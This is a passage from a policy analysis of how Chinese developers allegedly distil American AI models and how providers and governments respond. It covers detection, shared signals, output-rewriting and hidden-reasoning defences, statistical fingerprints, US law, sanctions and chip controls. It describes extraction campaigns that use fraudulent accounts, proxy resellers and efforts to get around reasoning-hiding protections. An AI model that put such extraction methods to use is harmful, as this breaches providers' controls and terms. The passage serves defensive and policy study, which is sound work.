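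Peter Wildeford and Theo Bearman, who work on AI policy, want providers to go further. In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, they propose identity checks for API customers, especially those who buy in large volumes, much as banks check their customers to prevent money laundering. They took the survival of proxy services as a sign that detection was inadequate. They wrote in March, and the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in September were many times larger, which supports their view.

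Detection also has to be fast. Anthropic says it caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, but it still attributed more than 13 million exchanges to the company. At Alibaba's alleged average of 1.6 million exchanges a day, a campaign would collect 800,000 in about half a day. DeepSeek used that many examples to train its Qwen students. Not every exchange makes a good example, but if a provider needs a week to confirm distillation, the copier may already have a useful training set.

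### Sharing signals between companies

A distiller that loses access to one provider can go to another, so each provider sees only part of a campaign. The proxy networks Anthropic described in February used both its own API and several cloud platforms that also sell Claude. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. The American agencies recommend that model providers, cloud platforms and resellers compare what they see. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, has published an overview of common distillation methods to help companies agree on norms and safeguards.

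The benefit of sharing depends on how the companies use the information. In this extension of the earlier example, every customer has accounts with three providers, whose tests are equally accurate and make independent errors.

| Who acts, and when | Distillers caught | Honest customers flagged | Share of flagged customers who are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One provider, on its own test | 4,750 | 9,950 | 32% |
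| All three, if any one flags the customer | 4,999 | 29,552 | 14% |
| All three, if at least two flag the customer | 4,964 | 297 | 94% |

A shared blacklist that any one company can add to triples the false alarms, and an honest customer on it would lose access to every leading model. Sharing evidence works far better than sharing bans. Real companies would gain less than the last row suggests, because their errors are not independent. For example, a start-up that legitimately tests every new model on 10,000 questions would look suspicious to all three.

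Sharing also exposes customers' data to more companies. Payment details and network addresses are the most useful data for linking accounts, but they are also what customers least want a provider to pass to its competitors.

### What happens when a provider changes its answers

Some distillers will get through any filter, so providers also try to make the outputs that distillers collect less useful. In the worked example of when copying pays, the copier saved money and time worth a total of $360 million. A defence that halved both savings would also halve the penalty needed to deter copying.

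*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared several such defences. The teacher, Qwen3-14B, answered 10,000 prompts (3,000 in mathematics, 3,000 in programming and 4,000 open-ended). Jiang changed the answers in nine ways and trained a separate copy of a student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on each version. The table shows the strongest version of each kind of defence. The last column is the teacher's own score after the change, which measures the quality an honest customer would get.

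| Change to the teacher's answers | Student: mathematics | Student: programming | Student: conversation (out of 10) | Teacher: mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | 78.4% |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 72.2% |
| Deliberately wrong answers to 30% of prompts | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 60.0% |
| Cutting answers off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 68.2% |
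| Final answer only, without the working | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 12.6% |

Paraphrasing the teacher's answers did not harm the student, but it made the teacher's code about a tenth less likely to work. Wrong answers hurt customers more than they hurt the student. Only removing the step-by-step working had a large effect, and only in mathematics. Jiang suggests that programming is hard to protect because finished code already contains the reasoning behind it.

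Small differences in the programming column mean little, because the test has 164 problems and a gap of 2.4 points is only four problems. The student could also already solve most of the problems, so there was little improvement for any defence to prevent.

Jiang judges each defence by dividing the student's score by the score of a student trained on unaltered answers. This can make a defence look weaker than it is. For example, if the student had started at 60% in mathematics, distillation would have raised its score by 7.8 points, and cutting the answers off would have reduced that gain by 3.4 points. The student would have lost 44% of what it gained from the teacher, but Jiang's ratio would still be 95%.

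The 12.6% in the last row probably overstates the harm to customers. A commercial model can reason privately before answering, so hiding its reasoning need not make the answer wrong. If the stripped answers in this experiment really were wrong so often, the student model's performance may have been reduced by wrong answers in its training data as well as by the missing reasoning.

### Rewriting the reasoning

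Ordinary paraphrasing keeps the meaning, and with it most of the training value. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, had a second model rewrite the teacher's reasoning traces with the explicit aim of spoiling them for training while keeping the final answers correct. They ask two things of a good rewriting method:

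student's accuracy with original traces − student's accuracy with rewritten traces > δ

teacher's accuracy before rewriting − teacher's accuracy after rewriting ≤ ε

Here δ is a large margin and ε is a small one. The first condition means that the copier loses a lot, and the second means that honest customers lose almost nothing.

Ma and colleagues found their best rewriting instructions by trial and error. One model proposed instructions, the researchers trained stand-in students on traces rewritten with them, and the model used the students' losses to propose better ones. The teacher was a 7-billion-weight model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, and the students had 1 to 3 billion weights.

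With the best instructions, the students scored below 20% on both grade-school word problems and the harder MATH collection. Rewriting cut their accuracy by up to 61%. The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on the word problems and 22% on MATH. More capable students lost more accuracy, apparently because they learned the faulty reasoning better. The effect persisted despite two attempts to get around it.

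The teacher improved because the rewriting model, gpt-oss-120b, which has about 17 times as many weights, corrected its mistakes. A leader protecting its best model has no stronger model to do the rewriting, so it should not expect the same improvement. It would also have to pay for each trace to be written twice. And a correct final answer doesn't guarantee a good explanation, and the explanation matters to a student or an engineer who checks the working.

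The experiment covered only plain fine-tuning of very small students on a single teacher's traces. A lagging developer trains much larger models on data from many sources and then applies reinforcement learning. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions, tuned on stand-in students, may not work as well on a real copier's unknown models. Still, the result shows that answers can, to some extent, remain useful to users while becoming less useful as training data, which had seemed doubtful after Jiang's results on paraphrasing.

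A provider could save money by altering answers only for suspicious accounts, as the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend. But because of false alarms, two-thirds of the people who received altered answers in the example with a million accounts would be honest customers. They could complain if their accounts were blocked, but they may never find out that they are getting subtly worse code or medical information. Silent changes are therefore acceptable only if the answers stay correct, or if the provider is far more certain that an account is distilling its model than it would need to be to ask for identification.

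### Anthropic's reported 90 to 99 percent

Anthropic relies mostly on hiding Claude's reasoning and giving customers a summary instead. Since the release of Fable 5.1, new API accounts can no longer change the parts of a conversation that led to the reasoning. Anthropic also uses models called classifiers to recognise attempts to extract the reasoning, and blocks the requests they catch.

Anthropic's claim in October that these defences had cut harvesting by 90 to 99 percent refers to reasoning tokens. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer of them. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%*, adds that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation and considers these defences about as robust as those that stop Claude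 from helping people make biological weapons.

This is the most encouraging evidence that a leader can defend itself, but Anthropic can count only the harvesting it sees. If it used to see 80% of all harvesting and has since cut that part by 99%, while the unseen 20% continued as before, total harvesting would have fallen by 79%. A distiller that kept its access would still get a fifth of the old total, which is a lot of data if the campaign was very large.

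The figure also covers only reasoning. A copier can still collect final answers, finished code and records of what Claude did as an agent, or use Claude to grade answers and write tasks. The accused companies allegedly wanted coding and agent skills most. In Jiang's experiment, removing the reasoning did nothing to protect programming skills. Hidden reasoning probably matters more for long software projects than for the short functions in that test, but nobody has published a measurement.

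Classifiers that detect distillation can also block honest customers' requests. Anthropic reports a false positive rate below 0.1%, which seems to be measured per request. At 0.1%, a developer whose coding agent sends 1,000 requests a day would lose one a day. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026), Anthropic may charge for a legitimate request that it blocks, even though the customer gets no answer.

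Hiding a model's reasoning traces to prevent distillation also takes them away from researchers. According to Interconnects, prominent early research on reasoning models used Gemini's traces, which Google later hid. Open-weight models still show their reasoning, so hiding traces also pushes researchers towards the lagging developers' models.

### Why a planted fingerprint is better evidence than resemblance

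A leader that wants to prove copying has to start from the finished student model, and that model's resemblance to the leader's own is weak evidence by itself. Researchers have tested ways to infer from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on a particular text, but most do little better than chance on large language models. Models often fail to reproduce text they were trained on, and sometimes produce passages that were not in their training data.

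A model calling itself Claude is also weak evidence that it was distilled from Claude, because it may have learned to do so from conversations that users posted on the web. The real rates are unknown, but if 60% of models distilled from Claude and 30% of other models called themselves Claude, the observation would raise a 50% probability of distillation to only 67%.

A fingerprint avoids this difficulty because the teacher's owner plants it in advance. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) builds on a common scheme for marking text. At each step, a secret key and the two preceding tokens select half of the vocabulary, called the green list, and the teacher's probability of choosing a token from that list is raised slightly. The list changes from step to step, so a reader without the key sees no pattern.

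A student trained on enough of this text acquires the same slight preference. To test for it, the owner gives the student n different beginnings of text and measures how often it continues with a green token. A model that never trained on the marked text should do so about half the time. If the measured share g is higher than that, the chance of such a result from an innocent model is at most

p = exp(−2n(g − 0.5)²)

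If a student chooses green tokens 52% of the time, 1,000 trials give p = 0.45, which is no evidence, but 10,000 trials give p = 0.0003. A preference too small for a reader to notice can therefore be strong evidence if the test has enough trials.

Marking has a cost, because the teacher sometimes has to choose a worse word. The older method favours all green tokens equally, including absurd ones. Xu and colleagues instead use a small stand-in student to find the tokens that will teach the preference most efficiently, and adjust each token by

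adjustment = q × (1 − G) if the token is green, and −q × G if it is not

where q is the probability the stand-in gives to the token and G is the total probability of all the green tokens. If G is 0.5, a green token with a probability of 40% gets an adjustment of 0.2, while one with a probability of 0.1% gets 0.0005. The method thus concentrates on words the teacher might plausibly have used anyway.

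Xu and colleagues tested the new method on word problems, conversation and programming, using a teacher with 7 billion weights and students with about 3 billion. On the word problems, at the same teacher accuracy, the new method reached a p of 0.01, compared with 0.09 for the older one. It also worked when the real student and the stand-in came from different model families.

The fingerprint weakens when only some of the student's data carries it, which is the realistic case because a provider would probably mark only suspicious traffic. When Xu and colleagues tested mixed data, they used a fingerprint so strong that the teacher solved just 52% of the word problems. Ma and colleagues found that the same model, without a fingerprint, solved 89% on a corrected version of that test. The two scores are not strictly comparable, but a fingerprint strong enough to remain detectable in mixed data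 seems to make the teacher much less accurate.

Ma and colleagues tried a different kind of mark, rewriting a tenth of the teacher's traces to contain a secret association between a trigger and a response. They then checked whether a student given the trigger produced the response. With five questions, they detected the mark every time in one student, 98% of the time in another and 55% of the time in the third. With 20 questions, they detected it at least 99% of the time in all three. An older method based on synonyms also caught nearly every student, but it wrongly flagged about three-quarters of the models that had not copied the teacher.

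With five questions, the new method raised no false alarms in 100 trials for each model. That is a good result, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. An accusation that could lead to sanctions needs a stricter test on many more innocent models.

### What a match would prove

A match shows that a model trained on marked text, or on text from another model trained on it, but not who collected the text or how. The developer might have bought conversations from a data vendor, found them on the web, or trained on the output of a rival's open-weight model. If Kimi K2.5 carried one of Claude's fingerprints, some trace might turn up in Thinking Machines' Inkling, even though Thinking Machines opened no false accounts. A provider could narrow down the source by giving each suspicious group of accounts its own key, so that a match would point to answers sent to that group.

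Testing more models also raises the chance of a false match. An investigator who tests 200 innocent models and accepts any p below 0.01 should expect up to two false matches. A fair investigator would fix the key and the threshold beforehand and report every test, including those that found no match.

Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, told Fox Business on 21 July that many Chinese models carried the watermarks of American language models, according to now財經's *AI丨美將調查華涉蒸餾美模型 貝桑:或制裁中國*. He said the administration would investigate and could impose sanctions. If by watermarks he meant statistical fingerprints, they would be the strongest public evidence of distillation so far, because they would tie American outputs to finished Chinese models, which the accounts and requests that Anthropic traces can't do.

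But in the reported remarks, Bessent didn't say which models he meant, whose watermark they carried or how anyone had tested for it. He may have used "watermark" loosely for models that call themselves Claude. In its September report, Anthropic describes distillation by seven Chinese developers but doesn't mention finding a watermark in any of their models. Bessent was also about to represent the United States in talks with China on AI, which gave him a reason to sound confident.

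Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's business with corporate customers, denied the underlying charge, saying that Kimi K3 improved because of original work on its architecture, not distillation of existing models. Global Times' *US' allegations against Chinese AI models reflect anxiety over China's AI rise* (2026) cited Chinese experts who called such American claims groundless. Neither response addresses watermarks, and a new architecture doesn't rule out training on another model's answers.

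Outsiders could check Bessent's claim without the Chinese companies' cooperation, because Kimi K3 and many other Chinese models are open-weight. An American developer that had planted a fingerprint could give the key to an independent laboratory, which could test the Chinese models and, for comparison, models that nobody suspects. Until someone publishes such a test, the claim adds little to the evidence from accounts and requests.

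## What can law, sanctions and export controls do?

Even a confirmed fingerprint would hurt a copier only if a court or government acted on it. American law gives a leading developer several possible claims, but they all predate distillation, and most of the accused companies keep their money and staff in China. The American government has more power over these companies than a court does, because they want chips, customers and investors from abroad. But as of early December 2026, the government isn't publicly known to have punished any company for distillation.

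### Breach of contract and fraud

Breach of contract is the most straightforward claim. The leader has to show that the copier accepted its terms and broke them, and that the leader lost money as a result. The terms plainly forbid customers to train competing models. But the contract is with whoever opened the account, who may be a reseller in Singapore or someone using a false identity, so the leader first has to connect the account to the lagging developer. It then has to put a figure on its loss. If the copier paid for its answers, the loss is mainly revenue from customers who later chose the copier's model. The number of those customers depends on how much distillation improved the model, which nobody has measured.

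A distiller could also defend itself by arguing that the terms claim too much control over a model's answers, which don't belong to the developer. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed a suit by the social network X against Bright Data, which had copied public posts in bulk. He reasoned partly that X was using contract law to create a private copyright system over posts that belonged to its users.

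A leading developer that won a lawsuit in the United States would collect little from a Chinese company with no assets there, because Chinese courts seldom enforce American judgments. A treaty obliges those courts to honour most foreign arbitration awards, so a developer whose terms send disputes to arbitration has a somewhat better chance of collecting.

Fraud fits the conduct better, since the accused companies allegedly used false names and sometimes stolen cards. To prove the crime of wire fraud, prosecutors must show a scheme to obtain money or property by lying, using electronic communications, but they don't have to show that any model learned anything. In *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court held that someone who lies to get a victim into a deal can commit fraud even without meaning to cause a financial loss, so a distiller couldn't avoid liability just by paying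 full price. It is less certain whether a model's answers count as property.

The United States has no extradition treaty with China, so an engineer in Beijing is unlikely to face trial. An indictment could still keep that engineer from travelling to many countries, and resellers in places that cooperate with American prosecutors face a greater risk of prosecution.

### Why stolen weights fit the law better

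Trade-secret law applies when someone uses improper means to obtain valuable information that its owner took reasonable steps to keep secret. Model weights easily meet the secrecy condition, but an answer that the leading developer sold to a customer does not, at least by itself.

A leading developer could argue that the secret is the whole pattern of the model's behaviour, which no ordinary customer sees. *Compulife v. Newman* (2020) gives this argument some support. In that case, a rival used a program to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a free website. The appeals court said that taking so many could amount to stealing the database behind the quotes, even though anyone could look up any one of them.

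The distiller would reply that it was reverse engineering. The Defend Trade Secrets Act, the main federal trade-secret law, expressly allows this, so a company may buy a rival's product and work out how it functions. But the Act counts misrepresentation as an improper means of acquiring a secret, so a company that opened thousands of false accounts would have a much weaker defence than one that bought access honestly. The leader would still have to link its own outputs to the rival's abilities, which Huxiu's *美国加速立法应对"对抗性蒸馏"* (2026) identifies as the difficult part of a trade-secret claim. A fingerprint would be most useful for proving that link.

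Computer-fraud law forbids entering a computer without authorisation, or reaching parts of it that are off limits. The Supreme Court narrowed this law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), ruling that a police officer who looked up a licence plate for a bribe hadn't violated it, because he was allowed to use the database. A customer who asks a model permitted questions for a forbidden purpose is in a similar position.

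Some of the alleged conduct goes further and resembles *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which an appeals court found a violation where a company kept using Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter and got around a technical block. A developer that returns under new names after a ban would look more like Power Ventures than like the police officer, and so would anyone who got past the encryption that hides OpenAI's reasoning traces. However, Huxiu points out that American authorities can rarely pursue such defendants overseas.

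Copyright is the weakest claim. American law protects only works with a human author, and leading developers generally give customers whatever rights exist in the answers. A leader that sued would also risk damaging its own defence in other cases, because a court that forbade training on Claude's answers might find it harder to permit training on a novelist's books. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, notes that American AI companies face many lawsuits from publishers and artists over their training data. The companies reply that training on such material is fair use, and in 2025 a federal judge agreed with Anthropic about books it had bought.

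| Claim | Against a distiller | Against someone who stole weights |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Clear breach, but hard to identify the customer and measure the loss | Strong against an employee, usually none against an outside hacker |
| Fraud | Strong if names or payment details were false | Depends on whether the thief deceived anyone |
| Trade secrets | Arguable, stronger with false accounts | Strong |
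| Computer fraud | Arguable after a ban or a technical bypass | Strong against an intruder |
| Copyright | Very weak | Uncertain for weights, strong for source code |

The last two columns differ mostly because of the leader's own behaviour. The leader never offers its weights to the public, so anyone who has them without permission must have obtained them wrongly, and an investigator can compare the suspect's copy with the original. American prosecutors have already won a trade-secret conviction over stolen AI files, against the former Google engineer Linwei Ding. By contrast, the leader routinely sells its model's answers, and a distiller takes only the answers it was sent.

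No leading American developer is publicly known to have sued a Chinese rival over distillation. A lawsuit would let the defendant demand evidence, possibly including the logs and detection methods that Anthropic has kept private. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) concludes that computer-fraud and trade-secret law are probably not enough against coordinated, state-affiliated campaigns. That seems right, though the larger obstacle is that the defendants are hard to reach, and a new offence wouldn't change that.

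### What the White House and Treasury have done

The White House memorandum of 23 April, NSTM-4, commits the government to telling American AI companies about foreign campaigns, helping them coordinate and working with them on defences, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. It imposes no penalty, and on punishment it commits the government only to "explore a range of measures". The next day the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing. In June, President Trump signed a second memorandum, NSPM-11, which ordered the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to protect leading models from Chinese distillation, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

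Competition law has slowed the coordination that NSTM-4 calls for. Just Security cites an April report by Bloomberg that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share little about distillation because they aren't sure what antitrust rules let competitors exchange. In 2014, American regulators addressed the same worry about cybersecurity by stating that antitrust law shouldn't block legitimate sharing, and Congress added legal protection a year later. The Just Security article, whose author's organisation has asked regulators for similar guidance on AI, recommends that the government repeat both steps. Doing so would take little effort and would help providers that each see only part of a distillation campaign.

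On 21 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further than the memorandum and threatened sanctions against Chinese AI model makers, according to a SiliconANGLE headline. The Treasury wouldn't need a new law, because the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) already lets the president freeze property and forbid transactions in response to a serious foreign threat. No sanctions for distillation are publicly known to have followed.

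The government sanctioned five Chinese entities in October over the trade secrets taken from Google, but in that case it could rely on the record of a criminal trial. For distillation it has only company disclosures and whatever intelligence it keeps secret.

### The bills in Congress

Two bills would create a formal process for punishing distillers. The House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283, came first, on 15 April, and the Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved it a week later. Just Security describes how it would work:

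1. Within 180 days, the government determines which foreign entities have carried out extraction attacks and which have supplied the fraudulent accounts.
2. It publishes a list of the attackers, reports to Congress 30 days after the assessment, and updates the report every year for three years.
3. A committee of government departments votes on whether to put each attacker, and certain companies it owns, on the Commerce Department's Entity List. American suppliers need a licence to export controlled goods to anyone on that list.
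4. The president may also freeze the attacker's property under IEEPA, but doesn't have to.

The assessment would have to cover the role distillation plays in each company's development. That could be the most useful result of the bill, since a government with intelligence sources might find out what outsiders can't.

The process is slow compared with AI development. If the bill became law at the end of 2026, the first assessment would be due in mid-2027. By then, a developer that releases a major model every six months could already have released the model it was using distillation to build.

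In the Senate, Bill Hagerty, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced the BLADE Act with two colleagues on 5 August. *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (2026), a statement from Hagerty's office, describes much the same approach, in which the government would name the foreign entities responsible and could then impose export controls and financial sanctions. The Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026) went to the Banking Committee the day it was introduced. Like the House bill, it protects only American-owned closed models, so it would not help an American company if a rival distilled its open-weight model.

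Johnson reports that Pat Harrigan, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat, proposed a third, milder bill in the House in October, the AI Cyber Defense Act. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology define a distillation attack, distinguish it from ordinary work with open models, and write voluntary standards for preventing it. The standards would cover attackers from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea.

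Harrigan believes China is deliberately staying 6 to 12 months behind, distilling American models for 5 to 10% of what they cost, and saving its money to leap ahead when the American market falters. Alibaba's planned investment of more than $53 billion is hard to reconcile with this view. Staying behind would also be a poor strategy, because a company that held back its own research would risk the lockout that Cohen and Levinthal described.

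None of the three bills is known to have become law. Bill Huizenga, the sponsor of H.R. 8283, tried in June to attach it to the annual defence bill through an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). The House passed its version of the defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, MeriTalk reported. On 8 December, AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the defence bill now included three measures on exports of chips and chipmaking machines, and that Congress was on course to pass them within days. The article doesn't mention either sanctions bill. Congress therefore seems closer to tightening controls on chips than to punishing distillation.

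Pressure for the sanctions continues. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a report in which two committee chairmen concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted from American models. They recommend penalizing illicit extraction.

### Blacklists and checks on cloud customers

The US government has already put several of the accused companies on trade blacklists for other reasons. It added Zhipu to the Entity List in January 2025, saying the company's research helped modernise the Chinese military. *US adds Alibaba, BYD and other Chinese tech champions* (Frontado, 2026) reports that the Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of "Chinese military companies" in June 2026. That list mainly restricts Pentagon contracts, but *Pentagon blacklist raises spectre of investment curbs for Chinese tech firms* (Liu, 2026) describes fears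 that it would damage reputations and lead to tougher sanctions. Both companies strongly reject the label.

On 24 November the Commerce Department added a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba and six companies connected to Megaspeed, a data-centre business, to the Entity List. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) gives the reason as a risk that they would divert advanced chips to China, and distillation wasn't part of the case.

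The largest recent change, a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November, affects every Chinese developer. It requires licences for arrangements that give Chinese companies large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Before that, Chinese companies could legally rent abroad many of the chips they weren't allowed to import. The House has also passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend chip controls to cloud computing, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. House passes bill to stop Chinese companies*.

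Such rules work only if cloud companies know who their customers are. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one of them trained a large AI model. These checks would reveal who is renting chips. Checks by model providers would help a government more in stopping illicit distillation, because they reveal who is buying a model's answers. Some cloud platforms sell both chip rental and model access, so a single check there could serve both purposes.

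Identity checks would catch fake customers more easily than real companies with hidden clients. An operator with 5,000 accounts in made-up names would need 5,000 convincing identities. A registered company in a third country that secretly buys for a Chinese developer would need only one set of papers, all genuine. The provider could spot it only by asking why a small, unknown company needs so many answers from the model.

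### Do chip controls reduce distillation or encourage it?

When Anthropic disclosed the first distillation campaigns in February, it argued that distillation strengthens the case for export controls. It reasoned that large-scale copying needs chips, so a chip shortage limits copying as well as independent training. Critics reply that the shortage is why companies copy. Lambert calls distillation a shortcut to more computing power, and FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports H.R. 8283, calls it a loophole in the chip controls. A shortage can both encourage copying and limit it, and simple arithmetic shows how far each claim holds.

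Training a student on collected answers uses very little computing. A common rule of thumb is

operations = 6 × weights used per token × tokens

Fine-tuning a model on a rival's answers takes so little computation that no plausible export control could stop a company from doing it. Suppose the model uses 50 billion of its weights for each token, and its developer fine-tunes it on 20 billion tokens of those answers. That takes 6 × 10²¹ operations, or about 0.06% of what Epoch AI estimates DeepSeek used to train V4 Pro. Fine-tuning on 400 billion tokens would still take only a little over 1%.

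But the same company also needs chips to pretrain the model beforehand and for reinforcement learning afterwards. In an example of the whole process, with invented figures, a developer would need 2,000 chips to generate its own training examples, and distillation would free those chips for training.

| | 10,000 chips | 4,000 chips | Effect of the chip shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left for training without distillation | 8,000 | 2,000 | Down 75% |
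| Left for training with distillation | 10,000 | 4,000 | Down 60% |
| Gain from distilling | 25% | 100% | |

The critics are right that scarcity makes distillation more attractive. In this example, the same answers add 25% to a well-supplied company's training capacity but double a poorly supplied company's. Anthropic is also right that controls still hold back a company that distils, because distillation makes up for only part of the lost capacity here.

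Selling more chips to China would not necessarily end the copying. Alibaba has its own cloud business and far more computing power than the start-ups, yet Anthropic attributes the largest campaign to it. Getting answers from a rival's model also costs hundreds of times less than paying experts to write them, however many chips a company has. With more chips, laggards might distil somewhat less, but their models would probably improve anyway.

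Chinese developers' experience provides some early, rough evidence. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report of 26 November carried by The Business Times, cites people familiar with the matter as saying that Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 that month but was running late, partly because American providers had got better at preventing distillation. One source said the new limits on overseas computing could delay the model until early 2027 or later. Moonshot normally leaves six months between major releases, and expected that to grow to a year or more if it lost overseas computing power altogether.

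If Moonshot released models yearly and each brought the same improvement as before, its rate of improvement would halve. Each year, it would fall an extra seven points, or six months, behind a leader that gains 14 points a year on Epoch's index. A longer interval between releases would probably bring a bigger improvement, so the loss should be smaller.

The report is the best public evidence so far that restricting access to answers delays a lagging developer, but the evidence is thin. The sources are anonymous, the word "partly" leaves room for ordinary delays in training a model of some 3 trillion weights, and Zhipu didn't comment. Zhipu released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that same week, and says a new design lets it match models three or four times its size. If that is true, the company quickly found a partial substitute.

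Blocking distillation and restricting chip exports together slows Chinese developers more than doing either alone. A company that can't train on a rival's answers needs more chips to produce its own, while export controls reduce the supply. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, therefore urges the White House to add a policy on the link between distillation and access to chips.

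### Punishing fraud without punishing distillation

A law against all distillation would cover a lot of normal work. Lambert and Lawfare have warned that broad rules would hurt American researchers and people who use open-weight models. For example, if the Chinese model that helped to train Olmo 3 had been trained on Claude's outputs, a careless rule could treat Olmo's American researchers as recipients of stolen goods.

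Fedasiuk would avoid this by punishing fraud but not distillation itself. A company that opened thousands of accounts in false names would break the law whatever it did with the answers, but a university could still legally train a small model on answers it bought openly. Investigators could look for false names and stolen cards in a provider's records without having to work out what a foreign model learned, which is the weakest part of the evidence.

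The rule would miss some copying. A developer could pay individual programmers to use Claude under their own names and hand over their sessions, or buy records of other people's conversations from a data vendor, as Anthropic says SenseTime did. Neither necessarily involves a false account. A rule that closed this gap would have to apply to many honest people who save and share what a model tells them.

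Critics of H.R. 8283 think its wording is too broad. Yam News' *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (2026) reports concern that the bill's definition of extraction relies heavily on breaches of a provider's terms of service. These terms are private contracts that differ between companies and change often, so an AI company could in effect widen a federal offence by changing its own terms. Critics suggest requiring both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction of a model's abilities. They also want explicit protection for open-source development and safety research.

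According to Yam News, the evidence requirements for the bill's public list are weak enough that the government could rely on AI companies' claims about their competitors without checking them independently. The critics propose publishing a summary of the evidence for each entry, which would let outsiders catch mistakes like the impossible release dates in September's joint advisory.

Sanctions can also harm people who had nothing to do with the fraud. The House chairmen found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy. A Just Security article that argues for government action accepts that an Entity List designation would burden American cloud companies and model platforms with extra checks. A freeze under IEEPA would reach payments, hosting and licences, and would leave American companies unsure whether they could keep using products they had built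 on a sanctioned developer's model. IEEPA exempts "informational materials", such as books and films, but it is unclear whether a court would count model weights. The article recommends long transition periods and general licences for harmless uses.

### What would deter Moonshot, and what would deter Alibaba

A start-up with almost no assets in the United States can ignore a fine, so the US government has to threaten something the company still needs from abroad. For Moonshot, that is mainly computing power. Restrictions that doubled the time between its releases would be a more serious threat than any American court judgment.

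But a threat changes behaviour only if the company can avoid the punishment by behaving well:

deterrent effect = (chance of punishment if it copies − chance if it doesn't) × loss

A company that expects a 30% chance of losing $1 billion if it copies, and no chance if it doesn't, has a $300 million incentive not to copy. If it thinks there is a 20% chance that Washington will punish it even if it stops copying, that incentive falls to $100 million. Wrong accusations and blanket restrictions both weaken deterrence in this way, because they raise the chance of punishment for companies that don't copy.

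Zhipu had been on the Entity List for about a year and a half when, according to Anthropic, it was distilling Claude. The listing concerned military research, so giving up distillation wouldn't have removed it. November's rule on overseas computing also applies to Chinese companies whether or not they distil, so it may slow them down a great deal without giving them a new reason to stop copying. The Commerce Department could give them one by making some licences depend on a company's conduct, but well-behaved Chinese developers would then get chips that the controls exist to deny them.

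Just Security makes a related point in favour of the House bill, which allows the president to impose sanctions but doesn't require him to. He can therefore offer to hold back if a company closes its false accounts and makes commitments that others can verify. He couldn't make that offer if sanctions were mandatory. The drawback is that a company may conclude, after months of threats, that he won't act.

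Resellers are easier to deter than the developers they serve. A proxy service needs payment processors and servers, and often operates in countries that cooperate with the United States. Its profit per customer is small, so a modest risk of prosecution could make the business unattractive. H.R. 8283 covers the providers of fraudulent accounts as well as the distillers. Driving some resellers out of business would raise the price of copying for every lagging developer, including those that American penalties can't reach.

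Alibaba has much more to lose. It has a foreign cloud business, its shares trade in New York, and it depends on international payments, so a full asset freeze could damage the whole group. But a freeze would also hurt American shareholders and customers, so Alibaba's managers might reasonably doubt that the US government would impose one. A smaller penalty, such as restricting one subsidiary, is more believable, and the government can extend it if the copying continues. The government has now used that penalty over chips, which makes a similar step over distillation more credible but leaves one fewer subsidiary to threaten.

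China's likely response matters most in Alibaba's case. On 27 July, Beijing accused the United States of "AI hegemonism" and warned of countermeasures if Washington introduced restrictions, according to The News International's *China vs US tech rivalry escalates* (2026). China has the means to retaliate. Its 2021 law against foreign sanctions lets the government freeze foreigners' assets and lets Chinese companies sue businesses that help enforce those sanctions against them. In October 2025, China also announced sweeping export controls on rare earths, metals that electronics and weapons manufacturers need, then suspended the controls as part of a trade truce.

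Beijing's only reported response to October's sanctions on five minor entities was a protest. Freezing Alibaba's property would be a far greater provocation, and an American president would have to consider the effect on talks over rare earths and whatever else the two governments were negotiating. Sanctions on a start-up like Moonshot are less likely to provoke retaliation, so Washington can threaten them more credibly, although the start-up has less to lose.

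## Does withholding the best models remove the incentive?

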